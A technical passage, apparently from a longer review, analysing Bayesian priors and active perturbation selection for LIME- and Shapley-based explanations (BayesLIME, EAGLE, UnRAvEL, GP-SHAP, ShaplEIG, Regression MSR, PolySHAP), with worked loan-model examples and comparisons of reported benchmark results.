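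Slack and colleagues call the target (W in their notation) the width of the credible interval, but in their formula it is half the width. Their proof sets the posterior variance equal to (W/z)², and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean. The 515 extra queries would therefore give an interval of ±0.05, which is 0.10 wide. A full width of 0.05 requires h = 0.025 and about 2,360 extra queries.

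The Python library tint, which has its own version of BayesLIME's regression, follows the same convention by reporting a half-width, the 95th percentile of the absolute distance from the posterior mean. However, its function for the number of queries doesn't subtract the seeds, so it would return 615 in this example. The function always uses 1.96, even if the user asks for 90% intervals.

The formula assumes the prior is negligible. An informative prior with λ = 400 would supply 400 of the required 1,537 units of precision and save 160 queries, even if its mean was wrong. With λ above 1,537, the interval would be narrow enough before the first query. Stopping at a target width is therefore safe only if the prior is as accurate as its precision implies.

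The factor of 4 applies to features that are on half the time. Tabular LIME keeps a feature in its bin only a quarter of the time, which raises the factor to 5.3 and the number of extra queries to about 720. The misfit estimate is also uncertain. Even with Gaussian gaps and equal weights, its standard error from 100 seeds is about 14%, so a total of 615 could easily be 530 or 700. Recomputing the number of queries as results come in is sensible.

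Very unequal weights cause larger errors. In the earlier example, where 10 of 100 perturbations had a weight of 1 and the rest had 0.01, the sample was equivalent to about 12 equally weighted perturbations. The formula would count all 100, so its total would be too low by a factor of about eight.

### Querying where the surrogate is uncertain

The posterior also gives the uncertainty of the surrogate's prediction at any perturbation, before the explainer queries the black box there. For a candidate with feature values x, let

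u = xVx′, with V = (X′WX + (λ/α)I)⁻¹

In BayesLIME, λ/α is 1. The predictive variance is s²(1 + u), apart from a factor close to 1 that is the same for every candidate. It is high when the candidate combines features in a way that the earlier queries have hardly tested. In focused sampling, Slack and colleagues use this variance as follows:

1. Query the seeds and fit the surrogate.
2. Generate a large pool of candidates without querying them.
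3. Compute the predictive variance of each candidate.
4. Query a batch that favours candidates with high variance.
5. Refit the surrogate and repeat until the budget runs out.

BayesSHAP can use the same procedure with subsets of features as candidates. Slack and colleagues report that focused sampling produced good explanations sooner than random sampling.

Chugh and colleagues object that the predictive variance leaves out the candidate's own proximity weight. The weights of earlier perturbations affect V, but a candidate far from the input can still rank first even though it will count for little in the fit. When continuous features are measured as displacements from the input, doubling the displacement quadruples u, which favours distant candidates.

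### Multiplying uncertainty by proximity

EAGLE chooses the perturbation expected to reduce uncertainty about the coefficients the most. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the posterior, which for a Gaussian depends on the determinant of the covariance matrix. Querying a candidate with weight w adds wx′x to V⁻¹ and divides the determinant of V by 1 + wu. The expected information gain is therefore

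½ log(1 + wu)

The logarithm doesn't change the order of the candidates, so EAGLE ranks them by wu, their proximity times their uncertainty. This can reverse the choice made by focused sampling:

| Candidate | Uncertainty (u) | Proximity (w) | Predictive variance | EAGLE score (wu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.30s² | 0.060 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.9 | 1.12s² | 0.108 |

Focused sampling ranks A first, and EAGLE ranks B first. Querying A would reduce the determinant by about 6%, and querying B by about 10%.

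For continuous features and LIME's usual kernel, the formula also favours one distance. In a given direction, u grows with the square of the distance r, while the weight falls as exp(−r²/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. The product of u and the weight is highest at r = 1.41ν, where the weight is 0.37. This distance is the same in every direction and at every stage of the sampling.

Concentrating queries at one distance can change what the explanation converges to. Suppose the black box returns x³, with x measured in kernel widths from the input. If random perturbations cover the neighbourhood evenly, the weighted linear fit has a slope of 3. If all queries are at x = ±1.41, the slope is 2. Both slopes are valid, but they summarise the function over different distances, and the second sample can't show that the function is curved. If the black box is linear, both samples give the same slope.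 Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling for bias and still recommend it, but any selective scheme should be compared with a large random sample, at least on a few inputs.

### Why the prior mean does not affect the choice

The ranking of candidates depends only on V = αP⁻¹, where P = λI + αX′WX is the posterior precision. P contains neither the prior mean μ0 nor the outputs y, so changing the prior mean from 0.22 to −0.15 would leave every EAGLE score the same. The ranking by predictive variance wouldn't change either, because s² multiplies every candidate's variance equally.

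This holds as long as the ratio λ/α is fixed, as in BayesLIME and EAGLE. If the program estimates α from the queries, as BayLIME's partial prior does, the outputs and the prior mean can have a small indirect effect.

With a fixed ratio, EAGLE's choice of perturbations doesn't depend on the black box. Given the same seeds and candidates, it would query two different models on the same perturbations. Chugh and colleagues illustrate EAGLE on a dataset of two interlocking crescents and point out that its perturbations cover both sides of the decision boundary. That coverage must come from the geometry of the candidates, since the score contains no information about where the boundary is.

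One advantage is that a program can plan all the queries in advance and run them in parallel. EAGLE selects the ten highest-scoring candidates at a time without updating V between them, so a batch may contain near-duplicates. Updating V after each choice would avoid this without extra queries.

The prior precision does affect the choice. Suppose a developer is sure that postcode has no influence and gives its coefficient a λ/α of 1,000, compared with 10 for income. Before any queries, a candidate that changes only postcode by one unit has an uncertainty of 0.001, and one that changes only income has 0.1. If both have a proximity of 1, EAGLE would query income about 990 times before trying postcode. LIME's perturbations usually change several features at once, so postcode would still vary somewhat, but EAGLE wouldn't select perturbations in order to vary it. If the developer is wrong, the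 prior biases the coefficient and also steers queries away from the evidence that would correct it. Reserving some queries for random perturbations gives some protection, and those queries can also be used to check for prior-data conflict.

If all features share a single, very high precision, V is almost proportional to the identity matrix. The uncertainties then hardly depend on the earlier queries, and the explainer may keep choosing the same kind of perturbation.

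### A Gaussian process instead of a line

Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, replace the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process, a distribution over whole functions that can follow a curved black box. Its uncertainty is small near points that the explainer has queried and grows further away. Their method, UnRAvEL, selects the point x with the highest value of

σₙ(x) − ‖x − x₀ − σ̄ε/log n‖

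Here x₀ is the input, σₙ(x) is the Gaussian process's standard deviation at x, σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the training features, and ε is a standard Gaussian draw. The first term favours uncertain points. The second penalises distance from a random target near the input, and the target moves closer as n grows. For standardised features, the target's typical offset from the input is 0.43 after 10 queries and 0.22 after 100.

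Chugh and colleagues object that repeatedly choosing points close to the input can bias the sample. Saini and Prasad acknowledge that the samples eventually coincide with the input, but treat this as convergence. With a deterministic black box, querying the same point again adds no information.

The formula also adds two quantities with different units, an uncertainty about the output and a distance between inputs. If the uncertainty rises by less than one unit of output per unit of distance, the score is highest at the random target. The uncertainty term then has no influence, and the method samples at random near the input. This could easily happen with a classifier whose outputs are between 0 and 1.

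A Gaussian process has no coefficients to report, so UnRAvEL can estimate each feature's importance from how quickly the function varies with it. This importance has no sign, so it wouldn't show the loan applicant whether a feature raised or lowered the estimated risk. UnRAvEL can instead fit a sparse linear model to the chosen perturbations, which gives coefficients as LIME does but has the limitations of a linear fit.

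### Do chosen perturbations give better explanations?

Slack and colleagues report a 53% average gain in Lipschitz stability for BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, but those runs used focused sampling, so the gain can't be credited to the prior. Separating the effects of the prior and the sampling would require running BayesLIME with random perturbations and ordinary LIME with the perturbations that focused sampling selected.

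Later tests found a smaller benefit from focused sampling. *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning* (2025), an earlier abstract about EAGLE, describes the method's improvement in Lipschitz stability over LIME on five datasets as modest. In the full EAGLE paper, repeated BayesLIME explanations agreed with each other about as well as repeated LIME explanations did on the tabular data, and slightly better on images.

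That paper uses four tabular datasets, with a 100-tree random forest as the black box, and two image datasets, with neural networks. Chugh and colleagues explained 50 inputs from each dataset. EAGLE started with 10 seeds and added batches of 10, each from a pool of 1,000 candidates, up to 500 queries. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity of the top five features between runs. The last column gives the best result among the five remaining baselines: BayLIME, GLIME, DLIME (which takes its perturbations from clusters in the data), US-LIME (which favours points near the decision boundary) and Tilia (which uses a decision tree as the surrogate).

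| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | UnRAvEL | EAGLE | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.501 | 0.802 | 0.834 (Tilia) |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.332 | 0.775 | 0.721 (Tilia) |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.276 | 0.822 | 0.783 (Tilia) |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.427 | 0.785 | 0.648 (BayLIME) |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.148 | 0.861 | 0.749 (US-LIME) |
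| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.099 | 0.825 | 0.920 (GLIME) |

EAGLE was the most consistent method on four of the six datasets and second on the other two. But taking the top ten of 1,000 candidates makes the perturbations less random, so repeated runs will tend to agree even if the sample represents the neighbourhood poorly.

The prior may also have contributed to EAGLE's lead over LIME. EAGLE's prior has a mean of zero and a precision equal to the number of features, so with 50 superpixels it is 50 times as strong as LIME's default penalty. When Chugh and colleagues varied this precision on the tabular datasets, agreement in the signs and ranks of the coefficients improved as the precision rose to about ten times its default. At 100 times the default, agreement fell on three of the four datasets.

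The comparison with BayesLIME is more informative because both methods use the same Bayesian regression. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. D-efficiency measures how much the posterior's volume has shrunk, and EAGLE is designed to maximise that shrinkage. For most inputs, EAGLE also matched BayesLIME's agreement in signs and ranks, using 60 to 240 queries on average. Neither D-efficiency nor agreement compares the coefficients with a reference.

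The 2025 abstract suggests that some stability scores are noisy. It compares expected information gain with BALD, a rule that selects perturbations where plausible surrogates disagree most. For a linear Gaussian surrogate with known noise, both rules compute the mutual information between the coefficients and the new output. Yet their scores for relative input stability, where lower is better, were 1.68 and 0.84. The rules should be nearly equivalent, so this twofold difference suggests that smaller differences on this measure mean little, although LIME's score of 52.44 was far higher than both.

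UnRAvEL's results conflict between papers. Saini and Prasad ran it 50 times on each of ten inputs per dataset, with 100 queries per run. On three classification datasets, including Adult Income, its top-five overlap was at least 0.70, while LIME's was at most 0.48. On Adult Income, Chugh and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.28 for UnRAvEL and 0.67 for LIME. The first study explained a support vector classifier, while the second explained a random forest and used 500 queries. More queries could explain LIME's improvement but not UnRAvEL's decline. Prasad co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the conflict.

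### What EAGLE's error bounds assume

Chugh and colleagues prove that the sum of the scores wu over t queries is at most 2d log(1 + t/d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, the limit is about 130 for 500 queries and 157 for 1,000, so doubling the queries raises it by only a fifth. The proof doesn't use EAGLE's selection rule, so the limit also applies to random perturbations. It describes diminishing returns but doesn't show that EAGLE learns faster.

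A second result bounds the error of the coefficients. It assumes that the black box is linear with Gaussian noise, that no perturbation vector is longer than 1, and that the queries provide information in every direction at a rate of at least κ per query. The distance between the estimated and true coefficient vectors is then at most e, with probability 1 − δ, once

t ≥ (1/κ)[(b + ‖β‖)²/e² − 1]

b = σ√(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))

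where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖β‖ is the length of the true coefficient vector.

Chugh and colleagues conclude that the required number of queries grows linearly with the number of features, d. This is true only if κ stays constant, which their assumptions rule out when d is large. A vector of length at most 1 has to divide its information among d directions, so κ can't exceed 1/d, and the bound grows at least as fast as d².

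For example, with σ = 0.2, ‖β‖ = 0.34, e = 0.05, 95% confidence and the best possible κ, about 2,160 queries are sufficient for four features and about 91,000 for 50 features, far more than the 500 used in the experiments. EAGLE may do well with fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't cover errors caused by a curved black box.

### When choosing is worth the time

Choosing perturbations also takes time. On COMPAS with 500 queries, Chugh and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds per explanation for LIME, 8.2 for EAGLE, 14.6 for BayesLIME and 102 for UnRAvEL. At LIME's speed, a user could query the random forest about 40,000 times while EAGLE chose its 500 perturbations, so random sampling with more queries is clearly better for a fast model.

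With slower models, making fewer queries can save more time than it takes to choose them. EAGLE needed 390 queries on COMPAS to match BayesLIME at 500. At n = 500, BayesLIME and BayLIME reached similar D-efficiency, although BayLIME samples at random. Choosing 390 perturbations took roughly six seconds, so making 110 fewer queries reduces the total time if each query takes more than about 0.06 seconds. At 0.2 seconds per query, roughly the speed of the Inception network in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the total would fall from 100 seconds to 84.

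More efficient code could lower this threshold. To find the variances of 1,000 candidates, tint computes a matrix with a million entries and uses only its diagonal. Computing each variance directly would give the same ranking with much less work.

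## Priors for Shapley-value explanations

Unlike LIME's coefficients, KernelSHAP's estimate Shapley values, so they must add up to the model's prediction minus a baseline, usually its average prediction. If the bank's model predicts a default risk of 0.71 for the loan applicant and 0.40 on average, the applicant's attributions must total 0.31. An ordinary prior on the coefficients can make them add up to the wrong total. One line of algebra corrects this, but the prior may still distort how the total is divided among the features. Some methods therefore put the prior on the function behind the Shapley values, while others start from a guess and correct its error by sampling.

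### Restoring the total

A zero-mean prior with a share of 20% reduces a total of 0.31 to 0.25. Informative priors can also change the total. The average explanation of forty earlier refusals adds up to the average total of those cases, which will rarely be exactly 0.31. Even if the prior means have the right total, the combined values can have the wrong one when the prior has more influence on some features than on others. Suppose the prior means for card use and debt are 0.10 and 0.21, the estimates from the queries are 0.21 and 0.10, and the prior shares are 50% and 20%. Both pairs add up to 0.31, but the combined values add up to 0.28.

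The remedy is to condition the Gaussian posterior on the total. Let m and C be the posterior mean and covariance of the coefficients, T the required total and **1** a column of ones. Then the new mean and covariance are

m* = m + C**1**(T − **1**′m)/(**1**′C**1**)
C* = C − C**11**′C/(**1**′C**1**)

The first formula divides the gap between T and the current sum in proportion to the row sums of C. If the coefficients are independent, each coefficient's share of the gap equals its share of the total variance, so the least certain coefficients change the most.

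Suppose two features have independent coefficients with posterior means of 0.5 and 0.3 and variances of 0.03 and 0.01, and the coefficients must sum to 0.6. The means add up to 0.8, which is 0.2 too high. The first coefficient has three quarters of the total variance, so its mean falls by 0.15 to 0.35, and the second falls by 0.05 to 0.25. Both variances become 0.0075, and the coefficients are now perfectly negatively correlated, because with a fixed total one can only rise if the other falls.

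The division of the gap depends on the covariance as well as the variances. If the two coefficients had a prior covariance of −0.01, the row sums of C would be 0.02 and 0. The first feature would then receive the whole gap, and both means would be 0.30.

Conditioning on a correct total can still increase the error if the variances are wrong. Suppose the true values in the independent example are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first prior mean was right and the second was wrong, with too small a variance. Conditioning moves the first mean from 0.5 to 0.35, and the sum of squared errors rises from 0.040 to 0.045. Dividing the gap equally would have given 0.4 and 0.2 and reduced the sum to 0.020. An overconfident prior on one feature can therefore increase the error in the others.

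### How KernelSHAP and BayesSHAP treat the total

A coalition is a set of features that keep the applicant's values while the rest take values from background data. KernelSHAP regresses the model's average output for each coalition on columns of ones and zeros. The full coalition gives the prediction, and the empty one gives the baseline.

*Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) explains how the standard method makes the attributions sum to the total. The Shapley kernel gives the full and empty coalitions infinite weight, so KernelSHAP always includes both. In practice, a program can replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as 10⁶. With a prior, giving the full-coalition row a weight of 10⁶ has almost the same effect as conditioning on the total, provided the program first subtracts the baseline from every output.

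*Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) restates BayesSHAP without a separate constraint on the sum of the attributions. In this version, BayesSHAP draws coalitions uniformly, weights them with the Shapley kernel and uses the zero-mean prior described earlier. The printed posterior omits the prior's contribution, a penalty of 1. To see how far the sum can fall when this penalty is included, suppose the loan model is additive, only card use and debt matter, and the explainer queries each of the 14 coalitions other than the empty and full ones once.

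| | Card use | Debt | Income | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Shapley values | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Penalty of 1, no constraint | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| After conditioning on the total | 0.130 | 0.091 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.31 |

A penalty of 1 is heavy here because the kernel weights are only 0.25 and 0.125. Conditioning restores the total, but more than a quarter of it now goes to income and years in the job, which do not influence the model.

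With many features, the shrinkage becomes extreme. For 20 features, a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth, and after 100 uniform draws the attributions would typically sum to well under 1% of the required total. KernelSHAP avoids this by drawing coalitions in proportion to their kernel weights and then weighting the draws equally. A Bayesian version should do the same, giving each draw a weight of 1, and should include the full and empty coalitions.

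Summing to the required total is only one of the properties that define Shapley values. Features that contribute equally must also get equal values, and a feature that never changes the output must get zero. A prior on the coefficients can break both of these rules, and conditioning on the total does not restore them.

### Gaussian processes and GP-SHAP

An alternative is to put the prior on v, the function that assigns an output to every coalition. Shapley values are linear in v, so for d features φ = Av, where v is written as a vector of all 2ᵈ coalition values and A is a known matrix. A Gaussian distribution over v therefore gives a Gaussian distribution over the Shapley values, with mean A·E[v] and covariance A·Var[v]·A′. Each possible v has exact Shapley values, which sum to the difference between its outputs for the full and empty coalitions.

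GP-SHAP, the method of Chau and colleagues, explains models that are Gaussian processes. The value of a coalition of features is the model's expected output given those features, so it is also Gaussian.

Consider a loan model with two features, where v is 0.40 for the empty coalition, 0.60 for card use alone, 0.50 for debt alone and 0.71 for both. The Shapley value of card use averages its contribution with and without debt:

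½(0.60 − 0.40) + ½(0.71 − 0.50) = 0.205

Debt gets 0.105, and the two add up to 0.31. Suppose model uncertainty gives the last three values of v independent standard deviations of 0.04. Each Shapley value then has a standard deviation of about 0.035, and their covariance is −0.0004. Their sum has a standard deviation of exactly 0.04, the same as the prediction. Because the prediction is itself uncertain, there is no fixed total to condition on.

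GP-SHAP therefore measures the model's own uncertainty, while BayesSHAP measures the uncertainty from querying few coalitions. BayesGP-SHAP, also by Chau and colleagues, adds the two variances. To compare the methods, they trained a Gaussian process on 25% or 100% of a California house price dataset and computed explanations from 50% or 100% of the coalitions. BayesSHAP's intervals had the same width for every feature, while GP-SHAP's varied. More data and more coalitions generally narrowed the intervals, and the uncertainty from having few coalitions fell more than the model's own uncertainty.

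BayesSHAP's formula overstates uncertainty when the regression uses every coalition. The house-price data have eight features and therefore 256 coalitions, and a regression on all of them gives the exact Shapley values. The interval still has a positive width, even for an additive model, because the formula's noise estimate includes the size of the coefficients as well as the misfit of the linear surrogate.

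Chau and colleagues also explained predictions about 569 breast tumours. For one patient, two features had average contributions of similar size, but the model's uncertainty was much larger for one of them. Ranking features across patients by average absolute Shapley value, with the uncertainty included, moved that feature above another. This ranking can make a feature look important just because its contribution is uncertain. For example, a Shapley value with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 has an average absolute value of 0.08.

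### Predicting explanations with the Shapley prior

The Shapley prior extends GP-SHAP to other models. Chau and colleagues start with a Gaussian process prior on the underlying function and derive the prior this implies for the Shapley values at every input. They treat existing explanations as noisy observations and predict the explanation of a new input without querying the model. On a diabetes dataset of 442 patients, they trained on 70% of the explanations and tested on the other 30%, with ten random seeds. The Shapley prior predicted explanations from GP-SHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP with lower error than a random forest or a neural network did.

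These predictions are internally consistent, since Chau and colleagues prove that they are the Shapley values of some set of coalition values. But they sum to the total that the earlier explanations imply for the new input. If that total is 0.25 and the model predicts 0.71 against a baseline of 0.40, the attributions fall 0.06 short of the actual difference. Conditioning on the actual total would correct this, and the method supplies the covariance needed to do it.

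The Shapley prior is also a more principled way to build a prior mean from similar cases than averaging them. One could use the predicted explanation and its covariance as the prior for a new regression, then update it with fresh queries. Chau and colleagues used the predictions as final explanations, so their experiment doesn't test this combination. They also assume that each model's explanations are attempts to reveal the true process behind the data. Earlier explanations of other lenders' models would therefore be a poor source for the prior in an audit of one bank's model.

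### Exact attributions for additive Gaussian processes

GP-SHAP has to estimate conditional expectations, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems for FANOVA Gaussian processes, which are sums of separate components, one for each feature and one for each combination of features. The value of a coalition is the sum of the components that involve only its features.

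The Shapley value then divides each component equally among its features. If card use contributes 0.12 alone, income contributes 0.10 alone and their interaction adds 0.06, card use gets 0.15 and income gets 0.13. Listing every combination of features would still take exponential time, so Mohammadi and colleagues use a recursion that computes the means and variances in time proportional to the square of the number of features.

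"Exact" here means no sampling error. The model's components are still uncertain, and the variances of the Shapley values include that uncertainty. This definition of a coalition's value agrees with the one in GP-SHAP when features are independent, but may differ when they are correlated. The method can't explain an existing random forest or neural network, so a bank would have to build its lending model as a FANOVA Gaussian process from the start.

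### Choosing coalitions with ShaplEIG

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate for any black box. It assumes that coalitions sharing most of their features have similar values, and it learns from the queries how much each feature matters for this similarity. The posterior mean of v gives the estimated Shapley values. If the queries include the full and empty coalitions, a noiseless Gaussian process matches both values exactly, so the estimates sum to the right total without a separate step.

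ShaplEIG chooses each new coalition by its expected information gain about the Shapley values:

1. Query one more coalition than there are features, and fit the Gaussian process.
2. For each candidate, compute how much querying it would shrink the determinant of the Shapley values' covariance matrix.
3. Query the best candidate.
4. Refit the surrogate's settings and repeat.

The target matters because coalitions affect the Shapley values very unequally. With 16 features, the coalition containing only card use has a weight of 1/16 in card use's Shapley value, while any one coalition of eight features that includes card use has a weight of 1/102,960. The output for the larger coalition may be much more uncertain, but knowing it helps mainly by reducing uncertainty about the outputs for other coalitions. The information gain accounts for both the weights and the correlations between outputs.

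Like EAGLE's score, this information gain depends on the covariance and not directly on the outputs. But the outputs affect the surrogate's settings in step 4, so the method can choose different queries for different models. For example, if card use turns out to change the output a lot and income hardly at all, later queries will reflect that.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 "players" (features, image patches, groups of training data or model settings). In many tasks, each query required retraining a model. They allowed up to 512 queries, repeated each task 30 or 100 times and measured the squared error against exact Shapley values. On most tasks, ShaplEIG was the most accurate method at every budget. On the rest, it was at least as accurate as KernelSHAP and the other established estimators, except over short ranges of the budget.

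They also kept the Gaussian process and changed only how they chose coalitions. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain output, the idea behind BayesSHAP's focused sampling, often did worse than choosing at random. ShaplEIG's rule did best overall, though it was slightly behind the alternatives for the first 100 steps on the large local-explanation tasks.

The surrogate is slow to refit. With up to 16 players, refitting took up to about two minutes per step, while computing the information gain took less than a second. With about 100 players, refitting took up to 25 minutes and computing the information gain took less than 30 seconds. In two minutes a user could make 600 queries of 0.2 seconds each, so ShaplEIG only makes sense when each query is very slow, for example because it requires retraining a model.

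### A prior learned with the model

In *Variational Shapley Network*, Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues (2024) train a model that produces its own Shapley values. For each input, neural networks output the mean and variance of a Gaussian prior for every feature's Shapley value. In the basic version, the prediction is a constant plus the sum of the prior means, so the attributions always add up to the prediction minus that constant.

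The right total alone wouldn't make them Shapley values. The network could predict 0.71 equally well by assigning the whole 0.31 to card use or to debt. Ketenci and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training. They compute Shapley values from the network's own predictions for subsets of the features and penalise each prior mean μ for its distance from the corresponding Shapley value φ:

(φ − μ)²/(2σ²)

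Here σ is the prior standard deviation for that feature and input. A gap of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.125 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.014 when σ is 0.3, so the means may be less faithful to the Shapley values where the network is uncertain.

Once trained, the network produces an explanation in a single pass. But the prior is part of a self-explaining model and is not updated with queries to a separate black box. A bank could therefore use the network to make lending decisions, but not to explain why its existing tree ensemble refused an applicant.

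### Correcting a guess by sampling

All the priors so far can leave a bias in the explanation until the queries outweigh them. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use prior information in a different way. For any guess f at the function v, linearity gives

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f)

Their method, Regression MSR, uses an f whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly, such as a linear model or a set of decision trees. It then estimates the second term from sampled coalitions and adds the estimate to f's Shapley values.

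For example, suppose the explainer for the two-feature loan model has the values of the full and empty coalitions and can make only one more query, so it picks card use alone or debt alone at random. The true value of v is 0.60 for card use alone and 0.50 for debt alone. Card use's true Shapley value is 0.205, and the table gives the resulting estimate.

| Guessed values | Estimate if it queries card use | Estimate if it queries debt | Average |
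|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.755 | −0.345 | 0.205 |
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.355 | 0.055 | 0.205 |
| 0.58 and 0.51 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.205 |

The average is right in every row, however bad the guess, but a poor guess makes the estimate vary more. In general, the standard deviation is proportional to the typical gap between v and f, so halving the gap reduces the standard deviation as much as quadrupling the number of queries. For Shapley values, the attributions also have the right total whenever f is right for the full and empty coalitions, because the corrections from the coalitions in between cancel when added up over the features.

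The guess has to be independent of the queries that correct it. If the explainer fits f to the same queries, the gaps look too small and the correction falls short. Witter and colleagues solve this by cross-fitting, in which they divide the queries into ten parts, fit f to nine, correct it with the tenth, and average over all ten choices. A guess that doesn't depend on the current queries needs no cross-fitting. The bank could use its average explanation from forty earlier refusals as a linear f, and the result would be unbiased even if the current applicant is nothing like the earlier ones. A large correction would also suggest that the earlier cases are a poor guide.

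### Error ratios against KernelSHAP

Witter and colleagues compared estimators on eight datasets with 12 to 101 features, using 40 queries per feature. They explained neural networks on datasets with fewer than 30 features and random forests on the rest, so that the exact Shapley values were available. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared size of the true values, averaged over the datasets.

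| Estimator | Mean relative squared error | Multiple of Tree MSR's error |
|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR (guess from boosted trees) | 0.000135 | 1 |
| Leverage SHAP (KernelSHAP with improved sampling) | 0.000457 | 3.4 |
| Linear MSR (linear guess) | 0.000535 | 4.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000876 | 6.5 |
| Permutation SHAP (adds features in random orders) | 0.00148 | 11 |

These are ratios of squared errors, so KernelSHAP's typical error was about 2.5 times that of Tree MSR. The advantage varied widely between datasets. KernelSHAP's squared error was 1.2 times Tree MSR's on real-estate prices, 90 times on the Adult income data and almost 400 times on NHANES, a health survey. The black box on NHANES was a random forest, which boosted trees can approximate closely. On real-estate prices, Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Tree MSR.

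Slides by Witter, Liu and Musco, *Estimating Shapley Values for Explainable AI via Richer Model Approximations*, contain results from before the researchers reran the experiments. In those earlier results, Tree MSR's advantage was 3.8 over KernelSHAP and 2.6 over Leverage SHAP. Tree MSR had the lowest average error both before and after the rerun, but the size of its lead evidently depends on the details of the experiment.

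Linear MSR shows that removing the bias can increase error when the guess is no better. With Shapley weights, it differs from Leverage SHAP only in its use of cross-fitting, and its average error was 17% higher. The gain in Tree MSR must therefore come from the trees, which can represent interactions that a linear surrogate can't.

### What PolySHAP adds

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco's *PolySHAP* adds products of features to KernelSHAP's regression so that it can represent interactions directly. A second-order surrogate has a coefficient bᵢ for each feature and a coefficient bᵢⱼ for each pair. The Shapley value of feature i is then bᵢ plus half of each bᵢⱼ that involves it. *PolySHAP* reports better estimates than KernelSHAP's on various benchmarks and proves that its estimates converge to the true Shapley values.

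Surrogates with interaction terms are difficult to fit because they have so many coefficients. Twenty features have 190 pairs, so an ordinary second-order fit needs at least 210 queries, and including triples adds another 1,140 coefficients. A prior that pulls the interactions towards zero would be a natural way to fit such a surrogate with fewer queries. An ordinary linear surrogate is the extreme case of this prior, because it fixes every interaction at zero.

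Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as second-order PolySHAP, without the extra computation. Paired sampling is a common technique in which the explainer queries each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features.

The algebra shows why pairing helps. Write zᵢ = 1 if feature i is in the coalition and 0 if it isn't. Between a coalition and its complement, the product for a pair of features changes by

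zᵢzⱼ − (1 − zᵢ)(1 − zⱼ) = zᵢ + zⱼ − 1

The right-hand side has no product left, so a linear surrogate can fit the difference exactly by giving half of the interaction to each feature. Anyone using a prior on KernelSHAP's coefficients should therefore pair the coalitions first. Otherwise, the prior may appear to help only because it dampens pairwise-interaction errors that pairing would have removed.

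### Very small budgets

By the bias-variance formula, a biased guess can still be more accurate than an estimate made from few queries. If a Shapley estimate varies as much as the card-use coefficient did in the LIME example, a fixed guess that is off by 0.05 has lower expected error until there are about 85 queries.

Witter and colleagues report that Tree MSR is less accurate than KernelSHAP in experiments with few queries, because the trees have too little data to learn from. Proxy SPEX, a method by Butler and colleagues, also fits boosted trees, but it keeps only their most influential terms and doesn't correct the remaining error, so its estimates are biased. It is still more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to about five queries per feature, but less accurate with more.

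ShaplEIG's results also fit this pattern. Its Gaussian process gives biased estimates until the explainer has queried every coalition, yet it usually matched or beat Regression MSR, which corrects its guess. The limit of 512 queries allowed only about five per feature on the largest task, which had 101 features, but 32 per feature with 16 features. A well-chosen prior on v can therefore remain competitive at more queries per feature than Proxy SPEX did.

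Neither Rundel and colleagues nor Witter and colleagues tested a prior mean built from earlier explanations. How a bank should use such a mean depends on how many queries it can run. With a few dozen queries, it should probably use the mean as a prior and condition on the total. With several hundred, it can use the mean as the guess in a regression-adjusted estimate, where an error in the mean makes the explanation less precise but doesn't bias it.
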